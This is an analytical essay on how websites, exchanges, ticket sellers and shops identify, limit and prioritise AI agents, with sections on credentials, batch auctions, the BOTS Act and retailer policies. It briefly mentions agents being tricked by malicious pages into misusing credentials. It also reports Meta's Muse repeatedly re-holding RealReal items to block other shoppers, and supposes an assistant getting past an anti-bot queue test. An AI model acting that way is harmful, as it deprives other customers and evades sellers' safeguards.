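OAuth, the standard that lets one app read a person's calendar in another, assumes that the user is at a browser to approve the request and that the app registered in advance. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) argues that agents fit neither assumption, because software may create them on demand, in large numbers, and they keep working after the user has left. A malicious web page may also trick an agent into misusing its credentials. Narrow permissions limit the harm, so an agent whose credential only lets it buy headphones could at worst buy the wrong pair.

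*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests a token that links an agent to its user's existing subscriptions without revealing the user's identity. A newspaper could then let a subscriber's agent read the articles the subscriber pays for.

AI agents do not yet have an agreed format for identifying themselves. The IETF's OAuth group took up agents acting for users in June 2026, and by July Sweeney had counted several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's next San Francisco meeting, and asks what it would mean for the people behind the agents.

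Cloudflare offers a partial solution called a Hashed User ID, which lets a website act against one abusive user of a shared agent without blocking the others. The ID also lets a site divide an operator's allowance fairly among users, but it doesn't show what any of them authorised. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that the company also announced a coalition on November 5 to take delegation to standards bodies, without naming its members.

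### Proving that someone is human

Personhood credentials let people prove that they are human without giving their names, rather than having agents identify themselves. An issuer, perhaps a government office, would check that someone is a real person who has not already enrolled, and then give them one credential. The person's device could prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. Each site would see a different code for the same person, so sites could not combine their records, but each site could still recognize a returning visitor.

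A person could lend the credential to an agent to prove that a real person is responsible for it. Chan and colleagues give this as an example of limited disclosure. Such proof is enough to enforce many rules. For example, a website can limit each person to one account, however many copies of a program that person runs.

The scheme would fail if people rented out their credentials cheaply. At an illustrative price of $5 per credential, a spammer who earns ten cents per account would lose money, but a reseller who makes $50 from each extra place in a queue would still profit. The credentials would also exclude anyone who lacked the documents or device that the issuer required.

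Websites already use a weaker version called Privacy Pass. After a client passes a check such as a CAPTCHA, an issuer gives it tokens to use later without revealing its identity. Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day. The tokens don't prove that each holder is a different person, and if a client misbehaves after using two of its 100 tokens, the issuer can't cancel the other 98.

According to Cloudflare, a system can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but no widely used system has more than two of these properties. The open web is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked client can come back under a new identity. Logging in through a large company makes users accountable, but that company learns which sites they visit. Cloudflare is helping to develop tokens that would let clients prove a good history with a website without showing who they are. Constantin (2026) reports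 in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft announced PACT, a protocol with a similar aim, in June 2026.

### Who keeps the list

The protocol needs no central authority, because anyone with a domain can publish a key and any website can check it. But a shop owner who sees a valid signature from an unknown domain still has to decide whether to trust that domain. Few owners have time to investigate, so most will rely on a list that someone else maintains.

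Cloudflare keeps one of the most important lists of approved agents. To join it, an operator must apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes operators whose traffic drops off, according to Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, which describes the program as both quality control and gatekeeping. The traffic requirement is the hardest for a small developer to meet, because an agent that websites block may never generate enough traffic to join the list that would unblock it. Browserbase, which hosts browsers for agents and has a partnership with Cloudflare, compares a signed identity to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many parties accept it (Browserbase).

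The working group knew about this risk. An early *DRAFT Charter* stated that the architecture should not introduce any new "choke points" around the identity of clients other than browsers. The approved charter is softer. It says the group will take care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks" and will address effects on the openness of the web.

In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, a commentary in Harvard's JOLT Digest, Chaffer argues that agents should carry portable credentials based on open protocols rather than depend on identities that each platform issues and can withdraw. He agrees with Amazon that agents must identify themselves, which Comet's assistant did not do. But he separates two decisions that Amazon would like to make together. The user's delegation should determine whom an agent represents, and the platform's permission should determine where it may go.

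His minimum standard, "Know Your Agent", requires the agent's identity, a link to the person or organisation behind it, the limits of its authority, and a record of what it did. Of these, Web Bot Auth provides only part of the agent's identity.

Portable credentials would let users keep their permissions when they switch assistants, and a new shopping agent wouldn't need a separate deal with every store. Websites would still have to choose which credential issuers to trust, so there would still be gatekeepers. Chaffer uses Bitcoin to illustrate how a protocol can enforce rules by itself. But Bitcoin's software only has to check whether a payment is valid, which it can do with arithmetic, while deciding whether an agent behaved reasonably takes judgment. Portable credentials are still preferable because they would make it easier to replace a bad judge.

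A website can also make being listed less important by allowing every unlisted signer a few requests and raising that limit as the signer builds a good record. The site would need to apply the limit to each registered domain, because an operator can create any number of addresses on a domain for free. It would also need to cap the total requests from all newcomers. Without that cap, a limit of one request a second per domain would let someone with 1,000 cheap domains send 1,000 requests a second.

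### Readers who stay anonymous

Signing is optional, and Meunier and Major write that their draft gives websites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. But if a busy server favors signed requests, unsigned ones get worse service. Someone who reads about an illness through a privacy service may look much like a disguised agent, and can't sign without giving up their anonymity.

Anonymous tokens could protect such readers, but they could also become a new barrier. Cloudflare acknowledges that a system built to prove that someone solved a CAPTCHA could later require them to own an approved device or have an Apple or Google account. It proposes judging such systems by whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device or browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. That is a demanding standard for a company that benefits from running the checks, and outsiders could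 hold Cloudflare to it. Montti (2026), in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, had already noted that PACT's announcement was about trust "on Cloudflare's network".

Cloudflare expects that without such tokens, many websites would demand an account before showing anything. This would be worse for anonymous readers than a token they could get without giving a name.

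### When honest agents are worse off

An agent can lose access to a website by identifying itself, even though honest agents are the ones site operators should most want to admit. Suppose a site blocks every agent that identifies itself and catches 30% of those that pose as people. An honest agent never gets in, but a disguised one has a 70% chance. Even if the site caught 90% of disguised agents, each would still have a 10% chance of getting in. If the site instead admitted 80% of the agents that identified themselves, identifying itself would be an agent's better choice as long as the site caught more than 20% of the disguised ones.

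A website that recognises an agent can also mislead it by showing it a different page from the one people see, which researchers call cloaking. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) concludes that identifying themselves remains a liability for agents until they can prove what they are. Proof would stop impostors from ruining an honest operator's reputation, but a site that wants to block or mislead agents can do so more accurately when they sign their requests.

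Slides from a 2025 IETF meeting on agents and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for bots, described agents as "guilty by association" with abusive automation and concluded that they would need special treatment. In practice, websites have to offer signed agents some benefit, such as a higher rate limit or a way past CAPTCHAs. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, with looser limits than the pages meant for people. Ordinary scripts might use these channels too, but this would do little harm if the same rules applied to them.

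### Which rules need identification

A right-of-way rule needs identification mainly when someone can gain priority by claiming to be something they are not.

| Rule | What someone has to prove | Suitable proof |
|---|---|---|
| A sidewalk robot yields to everyone on foot | Nothing at the time | A plate, for complaints afterwards |
| Every client gets the same basic rate limit | Nothing | None, though clients can evade the limit by changing addresses |
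| Known operators get a higher limit or pay for pages | Which operator is asking | A signature |
| An operator's users share its allowance equally | Which requests belong to the same user | A code for each user, without a name |
| An agent may buy from a customer's account | That the customer agreed, and to what | A delegated credential |
| Each person gets one place | That the holders are different people | A personhood credential or a checked account |
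| Urgent deliveries go first | That the delivery is urgent | A certificate and later inspection |

The robot must yield no matter who owns it or who is in its way, so nobody has to prove their identity for the rule to apply. The FAA's drone proposal puts the burden of proof on pilots, who would otherwise have priority but must give way to a drone if they don't have a transmitter.

Serving people before agents is among the hardest rules to enforce online. Signatures alone aren't enough, because an agent can join the people's queue by leaving its requests unsigned. The site would have to ask people to prove they are human, which burdens the group the rule is meant to protect.

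A website can give every unsigned client enough capacity for ordinary browsing and reserve larger allowances for agents that sign their requests. This provides most of the benefit of checking who is human without asking anyone to prove it. Most people would never notice the limit, and agents that wanted to work faster would have a reason to identify themselves. Operators with thousands of network addresses could still get around the limit, so the site would also need to cap total unsigned traffic during a rush, and some people would then have to wait.

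## Stock exchanges, ticket sales and online shops

Stock exchanges can identify automated clients more easily than websites can. Only approved member firms may connect, and the exchange knows which firm sent each order. It can therefore handle orders strictly first come, first served, but that favors the fastest programs, which people can't match.

### First at the best price

Most stock exchanges use price-time priority. The order with the best price trades first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest goes first. Suppose three sellers are waiting:

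| Seller | Order arrived | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | $10.01 | 100 |
| B | Second | $10.00 | 100 |
| C | Third | $10.00 | 200 |

Someone now orders 150 shares at up to $10.01 each. B sells 100 and C sells the other 50, both at $10.00. A arrived first but sells nothing because A wants a cent more. To sell before B, C would have had to arrive sooner or ask for less, such as $9.99. The lower price would have helped the buyer.

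Speed matters most when news makes a waiting order out of date. Suppose a dealer is offering 100 shares at $10.00 when a related price jumps, making the shares worth $10.10. The dealer sends a cancellation while other firms send orders to buy at the old price. If a buyer's order arrives first, that firm gains $10 at the dealer's expense, even though both had the same public information. With ten buyers as fast as the dealer, the cancellation arrives first only one time in 11. This practice is called latency arbitrage, and dealers cover the expected losses by offering everyone slightly worse prices.

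### What the races cost

Ordinary trading records show only who won a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses London Stock Exchange message records, which also include failed orders and cancellations. The data cover 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and contain 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

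Each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had about one race a minute. Aquilina and colleagues found that races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, which is at least 25,000 times as long.

The average race was worth about half the smallest possible price step. But races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and the researchers estimate that these races cost investors 0.5 basis points, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. Eliminating them would reduce the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%.

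Few savers would notice 50 cents, but the researchers estimate the total at about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They extrapolated that figure from one exchange in 2015, so it is only a rough guide to today's cost. Competition between fast traders hasn't eliminated the profits; according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), it has only raised the speed a firm needs to win.

### A delay of 350 microseconds

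The US stock exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). Orders for its trading system in Weehawken, New Jersey, first pass through a box of coiled optical fibre in nearby Secaucus, according to the investment association CAIA.

An equal delay helps, even though it doesn't change which trader's order arrives first, because IEX's own price information doesn't pass through the coil. Suppose a pension fund has an order on IEX to buy at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on US exchanges, and the midpoint falls from $10.01 to $9.99. The times below are illustrative.

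| Time after the price change | Without the coil | With the coil |
|---|---|---|
| 150 microseconds | A fast trader's order arrives and the fund pays $10.01 | The fast trader's order enters the coil |
| 250 microseconds | IEX learns of the new price, too late | IEX lowers the fund's order to $9.99 |
| 500 microseconds | – | The fast trader's order arrives and can sell only at $9.99 |

This protects only orders that IEX reprices itself. A dealer must send any change to an ordinary offer through the same coil, as the law firm Katten notes, and so still has to race the buyers. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, approved an order type that partly solves this problem. IEX moves such an order to a safer price when its formula predicts that the market is about to change. According to the SEC (2020), the exchange wants to protect investors from "execution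 at stale prices".

Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and BATS vigorously opposed IEX's application to become an exchange, Fortune (2016) reported. A federal rule generally requires markets to honor the best price on any exchange if traders can accept it immediately and automatically. Critics argued that a delayed price might not qualify, according to Markets Media. If the rule sent a trader to IEX, the offer could be gone by the time the order got through the coil. The SEC received 474 comments and approved the exchange in June 2016, deciding that such a short delay was compatible with the rule. In September 2025 it also approved IEX's plan for an options market (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change*, 2025).

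### Trading in batches

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive during each interval and execute all trades at the one price that balances supply and demand.

In the earlier example, a dealer is offering 100 shares at $10.00 when their value jumps to $10.10. The dealer usually has time to cancel before the auction, even if the buyers are a few microseconds faster. If the news comes so late that only the buyers' orders get in, the buyers have to bid against each other. If two firms each want all 100 shares, one at up to $10.08 and the other at up to $10.09, the price falls between those two figures. The dealer loses at most $2 instead of $10, and the firm that bids more gets the shares.

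*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how an exchange can fill the same proportion of each order when orders tie on price. *Libra* (2019), which presents another trading design, gives a formula for how much speed still matters if chance decides between two tied traders. If each batch collects orders over an interval of length *L* and the slower trader lags by *d*, the two orders land in the same batch with probability (*L* − *d*)/*L*, and the slower trader wins half of those batches. If the lag is longer than the interval, the slower trader always loses.

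| Slower trader's lag | 2-millisecond batches | 100-millisecond batches | 1-second batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 49.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 millisecond | 25% | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| 250 milliseconds | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |

The last row is roughly the time a person takes to react by hand. With an auction every tenth of a second, a person would still lose every race against a program. Batch auctions can therefore end the race between machines without giving people an equal chance against them. Investors would benefit mainly from better prices, which dealers could offer because they would lose less to faster firms.

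*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) objects that batching makes everyone wait and leaves traders unsure whether their orders will go through. A delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference to someone saving for retirement, but it could matter to a dealer who has to buy in one market and sell in another, because the second price may move during the wait.

Researchers also disagree about whether batching would make prices steadier. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested that it would make markets less vulnerable to very brief crashes. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) argues that batching would do little for stability unless markets cleared only about once an hour. Even if that is right, it doesn't weaken the case against speed races, which last a tiny fraction of a second.

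Major exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions as their main way of trading. They have a commercial reason not to, because they sell the fast connections and market data that firms use to win races. In Europe, some venues run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. In April 2026 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, documented a decline in continuous trading on public order books between 2022 and 2025, and growth in batch auctions and other alternatives. But the periodic auctions set their price between the best buying and selling prices in the continuous market. If most trading moved to them, those reference prices would become less reliable.

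### Duties on automated traders

Speed bumps and batches change who goes first, while other rules limit the damage that an automated trader can do.

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, makes brokers check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker must block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit, have an obviously wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. If a customer with a $5 million limit already has $4.8 million of open orders, the broker's system must refuse another order for $300,000, even if the customer's program predicts a profit.

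In August 2012 the broker Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still had old code, which sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule. Knight's safeguards had not stopped the orders in time, so the rule's value depends on brokers testing their safeguards as well as installing them.

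The EU's main trading law, MiFID II, has applied since 2018. It puts several duties on firms and exchanges:

- Firms must test their trading programs and be able to cancel all their open orders at once.
- Each automated order must carry a code for the program behind it, so that an investigator can separate one faulty program from the rest of a firm's trading.
- Exchanges must be able to slow the flow of orders and limit how many orders a firm sends for each trade it makes.

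The order-to-trade ratio is the number of orders, including changes and cancellations, divided by the number of trades, minus one. A firm that sends 10,000 orders and makes 50 trades has a ratio of 199, while a firm that sends 10,000 orders and makes 5,000 trades has a ratio of 1. A quota on requests would treat the two firms the same. The ratio can penalize dealers who have to update their prices often, so exchanges may give them looser limits.

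Trading halts apply to everyone. If the S&P 500 index of large US companies falls 7% from the previous day's close, US stock trading normally stops for 15 minutes. Trading in a single stock pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. Unlike speed bumps and batches, these pauses are long enough for a person to read the news and change an order.

Even a short halt can help. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, a five-second pause in a major futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices steadied. But a badly designed halt may speed up a fall because people rush to sell before trading stops. China introduced a rule for market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after the rule had closed the market early on two days.

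### The BOTS Act and the ticket line

Ticket sellers usually set the price in advance, so a fan can't get ahead by offering more. When there are too few seats, the fastest buyers get them. In 2022 billions of requests from fans, bots and resellers overwhelmed Ticketmaster's website during the presale for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, and the company canceled the sale to the general public.

The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It forbids two things:

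1. Getting around a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the order in which people may buy.
2. Selling tickets that someone obtained in this way, if the seller took part or knew, or should have known, about it.

The first ban protects both the queue and the limit on tickets. Despite the Act's name, both bans apply whether or not someone uses a bot.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and state attorneys general can enforce the Act but have seldom done so. The FTC brought its first cases in 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. Relix's *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group* (2025) described the FTC's August 2025 lawsuit as only the second enforcement of the law.

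In that lawsuit, the FTC accused the broker Key Investment Group of using 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Swift concert with a limit of six, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller for Evading Taylor Swift’s Eras Tour Ticket Limits* (2025). That averages 5.6 tickets per account, so a system that counted tickets by account could have flagged none of the purchases, although one business had bought as many tickets as 45 fans could.

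The broker had already sued the FTC in July. TicketNews (2025) reported its argument that the agency was treating the routine use of several accounts "as if it were the same as running ticket-buying bots". In its complaint, Key Investment Group (2025) called that reading of the Act unconstitutionally vague for brokers that don't use bots. The defence is weak if the accounts got around a security measure, because the Act doesn't require a bot. It is stronger if Ticketmaster posted a limit but had no real measure to enforce it, since exceeding a limit breaks the Act only if the buyer gets around a measure to do it.

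In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, alleging that the companies helped brokers bypass ticket limits and profit from resales, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). The FTC alleges that by 2018 Ticketmaster had flagged Key Investment Group and other brokers for using thousands of accounts. It also alleges that Ticketmaster warned internally of "serious negative economic impact" if it enforced its limits more tightly, according to the payments news site PYMNTS.

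A ticket seller that also earns fees on resales has a reason to limit purchases per account rather than per person. Fans can't tell whether one buyer is using fifty accounts, so a per-person limit works only if the seller is willing to check. Personhood credentials would make checking easier, but they wouldn't help if the seller didn't want to do it.

### Holding goods without buying them

An agent can also keep other customers from buying an item without buying it itself. The RealReal, a website for second-hand luxury goods, holds an item for 20 minutes when a customer adds it to their cart. Mia Sato, a reporter for The Verge who didn't intend to buy anything, asked Meta's personal agent, Muse, to put ten listings in her cart and put them back each time the holds expired. Muse kept them from other shoppers for hours, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings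 Back in a Cart* (2026).

A person could do the same by hand, but would have to return to each item 72 times a day, or 720 times for ten items. The shop had relied on people not being patient enough to do this. *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that the shop responded by making it harder for agents to log in, add items to carts and check out.

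A narrower rule would let each customer hold an item only once a day. It would stop the abuse whether the customer used an agent or renewed the hold by hand, and agents that don't abuse holds could still shop. Like a stock exchange's order-to-trade limit, it targets people who claim a place and don't use it. Someone with many accounts could still repeat the hold, though the shop could ask for a payment card before granting one.

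### Which agents shops admit

Online shops took very different positions on outside AI agents in autumn 2026. The table draws on *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (Apetrei, 2026), *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026), *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (PYMNTS, 2026) and *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (KQED, 2026).

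| Shop | Policy on outside agents |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks them from browsing and buying |
| Williams Sonoma | Bans them and offers its own assistant, Olive |
| eBay | Forbids automated buying without its permission, but allows some AI search |
| Target | Lets agents browse in some cases and blocks them in others |
| Tapestry, owner of Coach and Kate Spade | Sells through Google's AI tools, but keeps agents off its own checkout |
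| Home Depot | Says it will admit agents that identify themselves and their customer |
| Walmart | Admits agents that follow its terms |
| QVC | Lets agents complete purchases |
| Shopify | Has opened its catalogue of a billion listings to buying agents |

Amazon, which is suing Perplexity over a shopping agent, can refuse agents more easily than a small shop can. According to PYMNTS, 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases took place on Amazon's own website. A less popular shop that turned agents away might drop out of their recommendations.

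eBay's user agreement had long forbidden robots and "other automated means" without its express permission. The new version names buy-for-me agents, bots based on language models, and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review", as Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* shows by comparing the two texts. The phrase about human review suggests that eBay's main concern is purchases nobody has approved. But the clause lists buy-for-me agents separately, so an agent that waits for its user's approval may still need eBay's permission.

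Users can't tell from the agreement which kinds of browsing are safe. One eBay customer had used Muse for several weeks to compile a daily list of watches for sale when the agent lost access. eBay didn't explain why, though it said it had no blanket ban. In tests by The Verge, Muse sometimes sent people to outside sites that copied eBay's listings. So blocking Muse didn't keep the listings from it, and may have exposed shoppers to less reliable websites.

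Walmart has written more specific rules. In Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026), the company announced agent profiles, a dedicated connection called the Agent Gateway, and terms for agents. It planned to launch the profiles in November. Rijo (2026), in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*, explains how they would work:

1. The customer starts in the agent's own app, and Walmart creates a profile for the agent.
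2. The customer signs in to Walmart to link the profile, instead of giving the agent a password.
3. The customer approves each purchase or sets a spending limit, such as $50.
4. The agent's purchases appear separately from the customer's, and the customer can turn the profile off at any time.

An AI agent shopping at Walmart for a customer never receives the card number. It is also not allowed to change the payment method or do anything "beyond what the shopper intends", according to *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026). Walmart will block agents that break the terms. By default, customers must approve every purchase.

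This puts the delegated credential into practice and resembles the stock market's checks before a trade. Walmart enforces the spending limit, so a confused or hijacked agent can't raise it. But the company hasn't said whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month. Customers need to know, because an agent with a limit of $50 per order could spend $500 in ten orders.

Walmart would know which agent placed each order and for whom, and could help the agent find the customer's usual bread or milk without revealing their full shopping history. Walmart would also gain control over what the agent sees. PYMNTS found that 80% of merchants expect to pay a fee or commission on agents' sales. If agents favour the shops that pay most, customers could lose much of the benefit of sending their own agent to compare prices.

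Separate logins for AI agents may become the norm. In November 2026 American Express told customers that an agent using the customer's credentials "may no longer be able to connect", according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026).

### The payment networks' schemes

A payment network can investigate agents so that each shop doesn't have to. Visa says that before accepting an order, a shop needs to know whether the agent is legitimate, whether it is acting for a specific user, and whether that user gave it valid instructions. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its messages, and the signature shows the shop that Visa has approved the agent (Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*).

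Mastercard issues an "Agentic Token" in place of the customer's stored card details. Mastercard says that with ordinary card details, the card's issuing bank couldn't tell that an agent was paying and couldn't apply the right fraud checks. Mastercard, Visa and American Express all require agents to pass a certification program. An uncertified agent might still browse a shop, but it couldn't pay through these schemes.

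The networks also send shops a token that identifies the customer, so a regular customer can get a loyalty discount through an agent. But Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* lists personalized pricing as another use, and a shop could charge a customer more based on what it knows about them. Customers should be able to let their agents compare prices anonymously and reveal a name only at checkout.

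These schemes help a shop decide whom to admit and whether to accept a payment, but not which of two approved customers gets the last pair of shoes. If the shop serves whoever checks out first, a certified agent will usually beat a person.

### Should an agent wait like a person?

Suppose a fan tells an assistant to buy one concert ticket for the fan's own use. The BOTS Act doesn't forbid the purchase if the assistant waits in the seller's online queue and doesn't bypass any security measure. If the assistant gets past a test meant to keep programs out of the queue, doing so may violate the Act, even for one ticket. The FTC probably wouldn't sue a single fan, but it might sue a company that offered this service to millions.

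There is a good case for letting the assistant wait. It takes one seat for one person, as a friend standing in line would, and it could help a nurse who is on shift when the sale opens. But its speed gives it an unfair advantage over people buying for themselves.

Suppose 2,000 people try to buy tickets by hand in a sale of 1,000, limited to one per customer, and another 500 people send agents that complete the purchase before anyone can click. If the seller serves buyers in order of arrival, all 500 people with agents get a ticket, and the other 2,000 compete for the remaining 500. The seller could instead accept entries for an hour and draw the winners at random.

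| Method | Chance for someone with an agent | Chance for someone buying by hand |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 100% | 25% |
| Random draw | 40% | 40% |
| Random draw with 2,500 fake entries | 20% | 20% |

A ticket draw, like a batch auction for shares, makes arrival time within the interval irrelevant. Buyers in a share auction then compete on price, but tickets in a draw have a fixed price, so winners are chosen by chance and a cheat can gain by entering many times. The person behind the 2,500 fake entries can expect to win 500 tickets. The seller therefore has to check that each entry belongs to a different person, but it doesn't need to know whether that person or a program filled in the form.

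One advantage of a line over a draw is that waiting discourages people who don't much want to go. Sending an agent takes almost no effort, and if 7,500 more people each sent one on a whim, everyone's chance in the draw would fall from 40% to 10%. But willingness to wait is a poor measure of how much someone wants a ticket, because it favours people with free time. The seller can discourage casual entries by charging winners' cards immediately and printing their names on the tickets, with refunds only at the original price. That would also remove most of a reseller's profit.

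An agent should therefore be able to enter the draw for its user, as long as each user has only one entry. A draw could also work for a popular pair of shoes, or even for a single second-hand handbag. The shop could accept requests for the first ten minutes after listing the bag, then draw a winner. If nobody had asked for the bag by then, the shop could sell it to the first buyer.
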